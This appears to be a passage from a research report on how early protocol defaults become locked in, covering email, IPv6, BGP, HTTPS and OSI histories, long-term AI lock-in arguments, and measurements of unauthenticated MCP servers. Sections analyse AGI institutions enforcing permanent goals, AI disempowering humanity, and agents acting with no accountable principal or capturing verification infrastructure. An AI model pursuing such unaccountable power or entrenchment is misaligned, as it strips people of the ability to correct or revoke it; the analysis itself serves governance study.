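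Engineers added checks on top of SMTP instead of replacing it. SPF, which took shape in 2003 and 2004, lets the owner of an internet domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM, standardised in 2007, adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC, launched in 2012, connects both checks to the address the recipient sees and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail. As a workaround, the SPF list is stored in a general-purpose text field of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. According to *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), a dedicated record type would have needed years of coordination before anyone could rely on it.

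For years, neither senders nor receivers had much reason to adopt email authentication first. Publishing authentication records did little for a company until receivers checked them, and receivers couldn't reject unauthenticated mail while so much of it was legitimate. Senders also had to do most of the work, even though much of the benefit went to recipients. Strict rules also caused damage. In 2014, Yahoo asked receivers to reject any message from a Yahoo address that failed the checks. This disrupted many mailing lists, because the lists alter messages and resend them from their own servers.

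Google and Yahoo ended the deadlock over email authentication in February 2024 by requiring bulk senders to use all three systems. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and later reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to its users. Microsoft introduced a similar rule in 2025, when SMTP was more than forty years old. The checks still establish only which domain sent a message, so a fraudster who registers a new domain can pass all of them.

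### IPv4 and IPv6

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), published in 1981, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. In December 1995, the Internet Engineering Task Force published IPv6, a successor with vastly more. A device that has only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv6, so the plan was for everyone to run both until IPv4 was no longer needed.

*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) explains why the move from IPv4 to IPv6 went so slowly. Everyone already had IPv4, so a website or internet provider that added IPv6 gained almost nothing. Engineers also found ways to make IPv4 addresses go further, mainly network address translation, which lets many devices share one address. Each workaround made IPv4 more complicated but reduced the pressure to leave it. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet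 standards, asked for such fixes to include a plan for phasing them out and warned against becoming dependent on them.

Efforts to promote IPv6 didn't help much. The regional registries that hand out addresses reduced their IPv6 fees and offered training, with little visible effect. South Korea and Japan tried tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore tried mandates, but few of these measures were strong enough to matter. Some advocates exaggerated the benefits of IPv6 and lost credibility when others noticed.

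IPv6 use rose significantly only after the registries began to run out of IPv4 addresses in 2011. Websites had also held back for fear of losing customers. If a site switched on IPv6 before its competitors did, visitors with faulty connections might be unable to reach it and go to a competitor instead. On World IPv6 Day in June 2011, competing companies switched it on together for 24 hours, having agreed to switch it off afterwards. Some found no problems and left it on. A year later the companies made it permanent, and large internet providers promised to provide it to at least 1% of their users. Fewer than 1% of Google's users connected over IPv6 at that point, compared with a little under half by late 2025.

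### Routing without origin checks

The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989, to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in check that a network is entitled to make an announcement. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad and cut off YouTube for much of the world for about two hours.

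In 2011 the regional registries began offering a remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network allowed to announce them, and other networks can discard announcements that contradict it. They still accept announcements for addresses without a statement, so the old and new practices can coexist. Signing protects an address holder only where other networks check, but a carrier that checks protects its own customers immediately. Several of the largest carriers began discarding invalid announcements between 2019 and 2021, and because so much traffic passes through them, many smaller networks benefited without doing anything. By May 2024, more than half of all IPv4 routes had a signed statement.

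RPKI verifies only where a route starts, so an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the right network. BGPsec, standardised in 2017, would close this gap by having every network along the path add a signature, but hardly any networks use it. If one network on the path doesn't sign, the protection is lost, so the first networks to adopt BGPsec gain almost nothing.

### Unencrypted HTTP and the move to HTTPS

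HTTP, the protocol that delivers web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted, so anyone on the same network could read or alter a page in transit. Netscape introduced an encrypted version, HTTPS, in the mid-1990s, and browsers soon supported it. Most websites did not use it for the next two decades, apart from shops, banks and login pages. To use HTTPS, a site's operator had to buy a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches for the site's identity, install it and renew it regularly.

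Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about mass surveillance made encryption more urgent. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service backed by Mozilla and others, began issuing free certificates automatically. Browser makers also gave websites reasons to switch to HTTPS. They offered the faster HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, although the specification also allowed unencrypted ones, and in July 2018 Google's Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". The share of pages that Firefox loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to 81% in early 2020.

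A website could switch to HTTPS on its own and protect its visitors the same day, because their browsers already supported it. It could also redirect visitors from its old addresses to the new ones. Although HTTPS was this easy to adopt from the start, most sites went without it for twenty years. When a standard is easy to replace, change can happen quickly, but someone still has to give people a reason to switch.

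### OSI, a planned standard that lost

These histories cover only protocols that became dominant, which could make lock-in look inevitable, so it helps to compare them with OSI (Open Systems Interconnection). The International Organization for Standardization started work in 1977 on this complete set of networking standards, backed by governments, telephone companies and major computer manufacturers. Many experts expected OSI to replace TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs. From August 1990, the US government required federal agencies to specify OSI when buying new networking equipment.

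Agencies kept using TCP/IP because it already worked and, since 1983, had come free with a version of the Unix operating system that many universities ran. OSI's committees were still negotiating parts of their standards while TCP/IP gained users. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995. Official backing and an expected future user base didn't lock OSI in, because few people had built anything on it. Parts of the project survived, including the format of the certificates that HTTPS uses.

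For agent protocols, the best sign of lock-in is therefore the number of working systems that would break if the standard changed.

| Early choice | Cost of changing it | Who bore the cost | Time taken | What broke the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with no sender check | Publishing records, signing mail, repairing mailing lists | Mostly senders | About 20 years from SPF to a rule for bulk senders | A few large mailbox providers |
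| IPv4's limited addresses | New equipment, training, and years of running two systems | Internet providers and websites | 31 years and still incomplete | Address shortages and coordinated launches |
| Routing with no origin check | Signing statements and filtering routes | Address holders and carriers | 13 years to cover half of IPv4 routes | Filtering by the largest carriers |
| Unencrypted web pages | Certificates and site repairs | Website operators | 20 slow years, then about four to go from 40% to 81% | Free certificates and browser warnings |
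| TCP/IP, which OSI was meant to replace | New software and equipment | Buyers, including governments | Abandoned after about 18 years | Nothing |

### Ossification, or why unused features stop working

A protocol can become hard to change even when its own rules allow for change, as happened with TLS, the encryption layer under HTTPS. A browser using TLS 1.2 or earlier sent the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to reply with the highest version they shared. Instead, many servers broke off the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. So did many middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that handle traffic between the browser and the server. This was so common that the designers of TLS 1.3 stopped using the version field to negotiate versions. A TLS 1.3 browser puts the old number in that field and the real version elsewhere in the message.

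Engineers call this ossification. Once software relies on part of a protocol staying the same, designers can no longer change that part, even if the specification allows it. Unused features are the most vulnerable. Thomson and Pauly write that "mechanisms that aren't used are the ones that fail most often." A developer whose program has never received a new value has had no chance to notice that the program rejects it, and by the time a new value is needed, thousands of copies may be in use.

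IPv4's designers reserved about a sixteenth of all addresses, some 268 million, for future use without saying what the use would be. Different equipment came to treat these addresses differently, and nobody has managed to bring them into general use, even when addresses ran short. A small amount of faulty equipment can be enough to stop a change. Thomson and Pauly report that very few network paths mishandled TCP Fast Open, a way to speed up new connections, but that its designers still couldn't deploy it because it had to work nearly everywhere. Multipath TCP, which sends data over several routes at once, did better because a connection falls back to ordinary TCP where the path doesn't allow it.

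Designers usually keep a protocol changeable by making regular use of the parts that may have to change. Developers add new header fields to email and web requests so often that any working program has to ignore the ones it doesn't recognise. Where real changes are rare, designers can imitate them. In a technique called grease, a browser adds random, meaningless options to its requests, so that a server that mishandles unfamiliar options fails early, while its maker can still fix it. Grease tests only a small part of a protocol, and some participants have to tolerate the failures it exposes. Encryption also helps, because middleboxes such as firewalls can't rely on fields they can't read.

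A careful default can sometimes revive a feature whose adoption has stalled. Explicit Congestion Notification, standardised in 2001, lets routers signal that a link is overloaded without discarding data. Early trials crashed some home routers, firewalls began to strip out the signal, and adoption stalled. In the late 2000s, the makers of Linux and Windows servers set them to use the feature when the other side requested it, but not to request it themselves. This carried almost no risk, and few server operators had to do anything. Thaler reports that support among the million most popular websites rose from almost zero in 2008 to 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014.

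The gateways that companies now put between their agents and outside services could cause the same trouble as middleboxes. If a specification includes an optional field for telling other agents to stop a task, and nobody sends it for five years, some gateways will probably delete the field or reject the whole message. People may first discover this during an emergency. Regular drills would exercise a field like this one, but frequent new versions, such as MCP's revision of July 2026, only keep version handling in use.

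### A checklist for estimating reversal cost

Anyone setting a default in a shared protocol can estimate how hard it would be to reverse by asking four questions.

1. **Must both sides upgrade?** A website could adopt HTTPS without waiting for its visitors, while email authentication needed work from senders and receivers. BGPsec needs every network on a path. Costs rise steeply with the number of parties that must change before anyone benefits.
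2. **Does the first mover gain?** Thaler advises comparing benefits and costs for each party separately, including training, billing and legal costs, because a change that is good for the internet as a whole can still be a bad deal for everyone who has to make it. He also warns that wishful thinking tends to distort these comparisons.
3. **Can a few large parties force the change?** Mailbox providers, browser makers and big carriers succeeded because they controlled something others needed immediately. Governments that backed OSI and IPv6 had less success. A company with this power can also use it to protect its own business, as Google's handling of third-party cookies suggests.
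4. **Can old and new run together?** If they can't, everyone has to switch on the same day, which is impractical with many independent parties. Running both costs more, however, and the old system may continue to spread in the meantime.

Running the old and new systems side by side causes a problem when the change is meant to improve safety, because an attacker can choose the weaker system or pretend not to support the stronger one. Adding a secure option is therefore much easier than getting its full protection, which requires people to refuse the insecure one. Email, for example, had workable sender checks for about two decades before large providers began to require them. An estimate of how hard a standard is to replace should cover both adding the new option and refusing the old one.

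The number of systems already using a standard affects all four answers. The operators of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, switched it to TCP/IP on a single planned date, 1 January 1983. They could do so because the network had only a few hundred computers and the US Defense Department was in charge. In 2008, internet standards bodies could still make an incompatible change to the rules for domain names in non-Latin scripts because few such names were in use. A default that scores badly on the checklist is therefore most worth correcting while few systems depend on it.

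The checklist rests on so few cases that it is better for ranking defaults than for predicting how many years a change would take. Suppose security researchers find a flaw in the format that shopping agents use to sign their requests. Agent makers and merchants would both have to upgrade, and an agent maker that moved first would gain little until merchants checked the new signatures. But an agent could attach both the old and new signatures to each request, and the operators of a few large traffic filters could set a date after which they would ignore the old one. The change would probably start slowly and finish quickly, much like email authentication. It would be more like BGPsec if a new kind of signature protected no one until every company in a long chain of agents verified it.

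## When a lasting default could shape the long-term future

Internet protocol histories cover decades, but long-term lock-in is measured in centuries. The argument that a default could matter for that long has three steps: the default becomes common practice, the practice becomes law or part of an institution, and advanced AI then keeps the institution in place. The evidence for these steps is very uneven. Protocol histories support the first, the second happens sometimes, and the third depends on AI systems more capable than today's.

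### From a default to a law

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, warns that agent frameworks might settle on careless conventions, such as leaving an agent's authority implicit in its prompt, keeping memories with no record of where they came from, and applying resource limits only after the agent has chosen an action. Developers would then build these conventions into programming interfaces and protocols, and adding explicit authority later would be far harder than designing it in. The history of email authentication supports this prediction. Foster adds that engineering choices affect what governance is possible. For instance, an inspector can't audit decisions that a system never logged.

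Agents may also entrench practices among themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents, warns of informal patterns that become hard to change once enough agents follow them. Because these patterns are not adopted by a committee, there is no committee that can withdraw them.

The second link has less support. The closest argument is in *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), which is about how obedient, honest or cooperative AI systems should be. It argues that the public has few firm expectations about this yet, and that the systems people use first will influence what they come to expect. Those expectations then affect what companies build and what regulators require. The same could happen with protocols, but the effect would probably be weaker, because people are much less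 likely to notice how long an assistant's access token lasts than whether it refuses a request.

Courts and legislatures can also give a technical practice legal force, as California did with the Global Privacy Control signal. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shops on Amazon for users. Perplexity argued that the agent acted as the user's authorised representative, and Amazon argued that the agent had no right to access its site after Amazon had barred it. A ruling could turn one side's practice into law. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* treats the dispute as part of a larger choice, which early design decisions may entrench, between rule by platforms and rule by open protocols. But official backing doesn't guarantee that a practice lasts, as the US government found with OSI.

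### How AGI could preserve an institution

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case for the third link. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve complex goals without loss, and to run institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. It covers how likely this is in much less detail.

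The first mechanism in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is copying. The paper notes that constitutions and scriptures survive for centuries partly because people can store and copy the texts unchanged. But a text doesn't show how its writers would have handled a problem they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole AI system that had studied its founders' intentions, and consult it about new cases centuries later.

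Digital error correction would keep the copies accurate. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of damage. A majority of three copies would then fail about one time in 3,400, and a majority of five about one time in 100,000. These odds hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would also keep them far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could damage them all.

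An AI system may stop acting on its original goals even if they are stored perfectly, because it has to learn about a changing world and learning may alter its goals. To limit this change, an institution could restart the original version for each major decision, brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also have freshly restarted systems supervise those that had been working for longer. If some line of argument kept changing the systems' goals, a cautious institution could forbid it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

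The remaining mechanism is enforcement. Finnveden and his co-authors assume a "dominant institution", meaning one with uncontested military and economic power. Governments have fallen to foreign invasion, succession struggles, new technology and rebellion. An institution whose soldiers, engineers and officials were all loyal AI systems would have little to fear from mutiny, and it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from arming. It is unclear how much each of these causes mattered, though. For example, Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

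They are confident about storage and enforcement, but less sure that people could align AI systems (make them pursue the intended goals) and keep them aligned, because nobody can list every source of drift. They therefore make a conditional claim that permanence looks achievable if there is AGI, good enough alignment and a dominant power that wants permanence. No protocol default supplies any of those conditions. A default could contribute only earlier, by affecting who gains power or which rules those in power later choose to preserve.

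Stability can also be desirable. People might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, or an institution that resists every source of change except a democratic vote. Designers of long-term agent infrastructure therefore have to decide which kinds of change it should allow, because if everything is easy to change, good rules can be overturned as easily as bad ones.

### MacAskill's estimate for this century

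Many people doubt that anything short of human extinction could have predictable effects over such periods, because later events would cancel them. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, replies that past upheaval is a poor guide to the future. He thinks civilisation may soon settle into a stable state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Leaders have always died, and they have never been able to choose the next generation's values. Technology could remove both limits by extending lifespans indefinitely and by letting developers choose the preferences of AI systems. Settling space could have a similar effect if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, since the first owners could then keep them indefinitely.

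MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose there were only two possible futures, equally likely, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing. Events that made either one about 79% likely would reduce the variance by about a third. On his estimate, this century would settle a substantial part of how well the future goes, but most of the variance would remain.

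The figure is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, so it is weak evidence by itself. It also covers everything that might happen this century, and MacAskill doesn't assign any share of it to technical standards. But standards could still meet his definition of path dependence, which includes anything that changes what people should expect of the far future, even if it later disappears. A default could qualify by influencing a treaty or a constitution, even if engineers had replaced the software years earlier.

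MacAskill also describes how a short hold on power could become a long one. Leaders who are secure for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It requires the yearly risk of losing power to fall faster than the periods in power lengthen, and the same condition applies to technical standards.

### How long a standard survives

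If a standard has the same chance *h* of being replaced every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 5% a year, its chance of lasting fifty years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and its chance of lasting a hundred is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The table compares these results with those for lower rates and for a rate that falls over time.

| Yearly chance of replacement | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years |
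|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, constant | 8% | 0.6% | Under 1 in 100 billion |
| 1%, constant | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% at first, halving every ten years | 37% | 36% | 36% |

The 5% yearly chance of replacement is only an illustration, and it may be too high for the most entrenched protocols. At that rate, IPv4 would have had about a 10% chance of lasting the forty-five years it has, although it is also one survivor among many forgotten protocols. Even at a constant 1%, a standard would outlive most of the engineers who wrote it but would almost certainly be gone in 500 years, so ordinary stickiness is not enough for long-term lock-in.

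The pattern is quite different in the last row of the table, where about 40% of standards disappear in the first decade but nearly all of those that reach fifty years last indefinitely. Long-run survival depends on the sum of the yearly chances of disappearing over all future years. In that row the chances add up to 1, which gives a survival probability of about 37% (one divided by *e*, the base of natural logarithms), close to the exact figure. Under any constant rate the sum grows without limit and survival eventually becomes negligible, so a standard has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if something keeps lowering its yearly chance of disappearing.

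A default may need to last only until a law or an institution takes it over. Suppose that each year it has a 5% chance of being replaced and a 2% chance of being adopted into a lasting institution. Adoption then comes first about two times in seven. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a default with a modest life expectancy could still become part of a lasting institution. After that, its survival would depend on how long the institution lasts rather than on how hard the original default was to reverse.

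Finnveden and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that some kind of lock-in will probably happen eventually. If society had a constant 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it would never leave, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. This is a reason to expect some features of society to stabilise eventually, but not a reason to expect agent protocols to be among them.

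### Defaults that could make later change less likely

Most defaults affect people's ability to change the rules only by adding to the installed base. A poor format for product prices, for example, gives nobody the power to block a better one. A few defaults do affect who has that kind of power, and three stand out.

- **Who can revoke an agent's authority.** Suppose an institution runs on agents whose authority continues until their operator withdraws it. If neither the people they act for nor a court can do so, the operator can keep an unpopular arrangement running, and the yearly chance of change falls.
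- **Whether an agent may act or hold assets with no accountable principal.** Human owners die, go bankrupt and change their minds, and all of these create openings for change. An agent with its own funds and nobody behind it could carry on regardless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that long-running agents can accumulate resources and information.
- **Who controls admission to the network.** Chaffer warns that central registries would make an agent's ability to act depend on a handful of gatekeepers. A gatekeeper could refuse agents that use a competing protocol, which would directly reduce the chance of replacement.

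The default on accountable principals is the hardest to judge. As Chan and colleagues point out, aligning an agent with its user doesn't assure anyone else that some human will answer for an illegal instruction. But legislatures might one day decide that some AI systems should own property. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that AI systems with goals of their own should have legal rights and duties, because these would give them a reason to behave well. AI Frontiers treats legal personhood, including a right to sue and be sued, as a future possibility with trade-offs. A payment system that lets ownerless agents hold money by default would start to settle this question before any legislature had considered it.

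Competition might correct a bad default in any of these areas, since customers can leave a product that serves them badly. MacAskill and Davidson accept that market pressure will considerably narrow the range of AI characters, but they argue that it does little about rare situations, because companies seldom gain or lose customers over them. This argument applies well to revocation, since a buyer may use an agent for years without learning that nobody can stop it quickly.

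### The case that defaults won't matter for this long

Sceptics can point out that message formats are neither values nor concentrations of power, the things known to last for centuries. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any particular regime. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research, discusses AI takeover, stable authoritarianism, concentrated power and the gradual loss of human influence. All of these concern who holds power, and a technical standard would at most contribute to one of them. Values also seem able to outlive the arrangements that produced them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago.

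This objection holds for most of a protocol specification. The far future is not a good reason to choose a particular message format or field name. The objection is much weaker against the three defaults above, because those assign power. The historical research also supports both sides. If values can outlast the institution that produced them, a default that people live with for thirty years might leave lasting habits, such as expecting platforms to decide whose agents may act. That is speculative, and nobody has shown it for a technical standard.

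Another objection is that AI will make it easy to switch to a better protocol. Coding agents could rewrite thousands of integrations, run the old and new protocols side by side and translate between them. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to lower the cost of processing information, checking quality, monitoring compliance and making credible contracts. They are writing about markets, but the same savings would help companies agree on a new standard and hold each other to a switching date. Even without AI, an early design doesn't always become fixed. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) notes that QUIC, a protocol for carrying web traffic that began at Google, went through years of standardisation and significant redesign before it became part of the internet's foundations.

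If this is right, the yearly chance of replacing an ordinary agent protocol could be well above 5%, and estimates based on email and IPv4 are too pessimistic. Easier migration helps less where the work of migrating isn't the main obstacle. Even if AI wrote all the software for free, BGPsec would still protect almost nobody until whole chains of networks adopted it. A gatekeeper who profits from a registry has no more reason to give it up when leaving becomes easier for everyone else, unless the others can leave together. Hardware also limits migration, since robots and industrial machines can't simply be replaced every two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, considers replacing increasingly entrenched agent protocols less tractable and has focused a funding call on testing and strengthening existing ones.

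The most serious objection is that later institutions can override any protocol. Goldstein and Salib compare predictions of lock-in to Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Marx identified real trends, they argue, but failed to foresee how democracies and markets would respond. The US government broke up Standard Oil despite its enormous early advantage. Voters can remove the people in charge when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know the best policy in advance. A parliament could likewise regulate a harmful registry or take it over.

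Goldstein and Salib also dispute the third link. They argue that no institution in history has been dominant in the sense that *AGI and Lock-in* requires, and they see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to such an institution. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist largely to prevent that kind of dominance. Groups that disagree could in theory ask an AI system to enforce a permanent bargain between them, but they already have contracts and legislation, and it is unclear why they would prefer a bargain they could never escape.

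MacAskill answers that lock-in doesn't strictly need a single world power. Countries could each entrench their own institutions, or sign treaties that AI systems enforce on both sides. But having several powers weakens the case for permanence, because rivals can still conquer or outgrow each other. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, objected that competing AI institutions would keep evolving through natural selection. The full paper relies on defence remaining much easier than attack, and it acknowledges that every period when this was true has so far been temporary.

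Goldstein and Salib therefore show that the third link depends mainly on politics, and that a technical default could never produce long-term lock-in without a political failure. They don't show that institutions will be able to correct every default, because correction requires practical means. They acknowledge that cheap copying of AI systems could let whoever buys the most computing power win elections, unless the law limits AI votes or AI reproduction. Enforcing such a law would require a reliable way to tell AI systems apart and find out whom each one serves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents could attack or capture the infrastructure that verifies them. Similarly, a court can order an agent to stop, but the order achieves little if nobody within the court's reach can revoke the agent's access.

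## Authentication between agents and tools: has an early default hardened?

MCP is a good test case for early defaults because researchers have measured what its developers built in its first two years. The first version had no authorization, and it has been optional ever since, so the default of not requiring it has lasted two years. That default has hardened, though, only if it would now be very difficult to change, and the evidence on that is mixed.

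### Why authorization started as an optional extra

MCP began as a way for an AI application to use tools on the same computer. The application starts the MCP server and exchanges messages with it over stdio (standard input and output), a channel between programs on one machine. Other computers can't reach the server directly, and anyone able to start it already has the user's access to that machine, so a sign-in step would have added work and very little protection.

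A remote server receives requests over the internet and has to distinguish its users' agents from everyone else's. Under the rules that Model Context Protocol (2025) published in March 2025, remote servers had to reject callers without valid credentials only "when authorization is required", so each developer decided whether to require it. Later revisions, traced in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), made the authorization procedure stricter for developers who used it. Since June 2025, for example, their servers have had to check that a token is meant for them and not for another service.

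In the final specification of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorization "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". A remote server that supports authorization SHOULD follow the standard OAuth procedure, which means it is expected to unless there is a good reason not to. A local server SHOULD NOT, and takes its credentials from the computer's own settings. Absolute requirements, marked MUST, include rejecting tokens meant for another service, but they apply only to implementations that have opted in to authorization, so a remote server that lets anyone in complies fully with the specification.

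The sentence that makes authorization optional is the same in the June 2025 and November 2025 revisions of the MCP specification. Even specialists can miss it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) describes the June 2025 revision as making OAuth compulsory for hosted servers that serve many customers.

There is a reasonable case for leaving authorization optional, since a server that offers weather forecasts or public documentation gains little from making people sign in. The problem is that developers who never consider the question also end up with open servers.

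### How the local setting reached the internet

Templates and frameworks can come with settings that are convenient for testing on one machine but may stay in the code when it moves to another. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of thousands of published MCP servers and found three settings behind most of the unauthenticated exposure. One accepts connections from any network instead of only from the same computer, another lets code on any website call the server, and the third switches authentication off. Kraishan calls them the path of least resistance in current templates and frameworks. The scan covered finished servers, not the templates themselves, so the link to templates is an inference, but it would explain why so many unconnected developers made the same choices.

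These settings usually do little harm on a laptop. However, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that popular cloud hosting services give each program a public web address without requiring authentication. A developer who uploads a local server to one of these services puts it on the open internet, perhaps without meaning to let strangers use it.

Some hosts have the opposite default. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts a sign-in step in front of all of them, so their developers don't have to add one. In June 2025 Sohail reached 56 servers hosted by Smithery and 20 hosted elsewhere. Seven of the 20 listed their tools without requiring a sign-in, but none of the 56 did. All the Smithery servers sit behind the same gateway, so they are closer to one observation than to 56, and careful developers may be more likely to choose such a host. Even so, Smithery reversed the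 default for its customers without any change to the specification.

### Why three counts of open servers disagree

Three studies in 2026 estimated how many MCP servers lack authentication, with results from under 7% to over 90%.

| Study | What it examined | What counted as unauthenticated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | Tools exposed with no login, token or key | 40.55% |
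| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers, out of 640 confirmed | No OAuth, even if the server required a token or key | 91.8% |
| Kraishan, September 2026 | Source code of 14,353 servers in MCP's public registry | Code that opened the server to any network or website, or switched authentication off | 9.57% observed, 6.83% after correction |

Much of the gap between the first two figures comes from their definitions. Zhou and colleagues found that, besides the open servers, 29% relied on a fixed token or an API key and about 30% used OAuth. If they had counted all servers without OAuth, as Padilla did, their figure would have been 69.55%, much closer to Padilla's 91.8%.

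The rest of that gap probably reflects how the researchers found their servers. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each of 28,715 candidates an MCP greeting to check for a correct reply. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and package directories where hobby projects are common. Padilla also tested only 414 of the 640 confirmed servers. If servers behind a login were harder to test, the tested group would contain too few of them.

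Kraishan read code and never contacted a live server. The public registry, where developers list their servers, includes many packages that people install on their own computers, where a missing login matters much less. The scanner also looked for settings that open a server up, so it would probably miss servers whose developers never wrote any authentication. To correct for false alarms, Kraishan checked 42 of the flagged cases by hand and judged 30 of them to be real. Multiplying 9.57% by 30/42 gives about 6.8%, with a plausible range of 5.4% to 7.9%. This correction doesn't account for cases the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats the result as a lower bound.

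The 40.55% figure is the most direct estimate of the share of live remote servers that a stranger could use, but it is a poor measure of harm. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, although one exposed a company's customer records by mistake. None of the three studies estimates the most important figure, which is what share of the servers that handle private data or consequential actions are open by accident.

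The figures of 40.55% in May, 91.8% in July and 6.8% in September don't establish a trend, because they come from different methods and no study measured authentication the same way at two dates. Finding out whether the default is weakening would require repeating one of these counts with the same method.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The strongest evidence against hardening is that the maintainers rebuilt the core of the protocol twenty months after its launch. Until then, a client opened a connection with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session ID that the client attached to every later request. Sessions tied the client to one copy of the server unless all the copies shared a record of open sessions. The July revision made the protocol stateless by removing the handshake and the session. A client built only for the new version can't use a server that supports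 only the old one.

The maintainers gave developers ten weeks to test a finished draft and had updated SDKs in four programming languages ready on release day. GitHub (2026) supported the new version before its official release, using a wrapper that let old and new clients share the same sign-in feature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, cloud platforms and toolmakers had working versions in use within days of the release.

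The revision also tightened authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that when a reply identifies the authorization server that sent it, the client must check that this is the server it meant to contact. Clients also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. The maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application register with an authorization server on the spot. Under the replacement, an application identifies itself with a web address where the server can read a description of it.

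Dynamic registration had been a weak point. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, with flaws related to dynamic registration in 96.6%. They deliberately picked servers that supported dynamic registration, so the figure doesn't describe all OAuth servers. Still, the results show that a server can use authorization and implement it badly. The July changes address part of that problem.

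However, these rules apply only to developers who choose to use authorization. The maintainers were willing to break thousands of existing connections, but they kept authorization optional. One explanation is that removing sessions and requiring authorization would benefit different people. Removing sessions made servers cheaper and easier to run, and Model Context Protocol (2026) described it as one of the features developers had requested most. The same announcement identified authorization as the part of MCP that takes implementers the most time to integrate. Requiring it would give the operator of a small open server more work and, in many cases, no obvious benefit.

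The July revision therefore shows that MCP can still change fundamentally when its developers want the change. It is weaker evidence that MCP could adopt a safety rule that many of them would find a nuisance. The revision may also have been an unusually easy time to add such a rule, since developers had to rewrite their connection code anyway, although a sign-in requirement might have made some of them put off the upgrade.

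### How quickly servers disappear

If developers replace MCP servers often, a safer template could spread without anyone repairing the old ones. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one scan, and 41.6% of them were missing from the next scan about three days later. Some may just have been offline or moved to a new address, but the figure suggests that many servers are short-lived.

That rate does not apply to every server. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 remote servers at random from the public registry. In October, 626 of them replied in a way that revealed which version of the protocol they used, and a month later only 68 of those (11%) had stopped responding. At a loss of 41.6% every three days, fewer than 1% would have been left by then. Registered servers are presumably more serious projects than many that turn up in an internet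 scan. The long-lived ones are probably more likely to hold data worth protecting, and a new template would reach them last.

The registry is also growing fast. Wang and colleagues could trace the history of 991 of their sampled entries, and 581 of these first appeared after late August 2026, making them less than two months old in October. A safer template released that summer could therefore have shaped more than half of the traced entries.

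But new servers don't automatically support the new protocol. In October, 499 of the 1,000 servers responded only to the old one. At most 419 of the 1,000 entries could have been older than late August, so developers must have listed at least 80 of the old-protocol servers after that, when the revision was already about a month old. They may have built some of these servers earlier. Even so, turnover helps only if the templates change, and people often keep copying old ones.

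### Have older servers followed the new rules?

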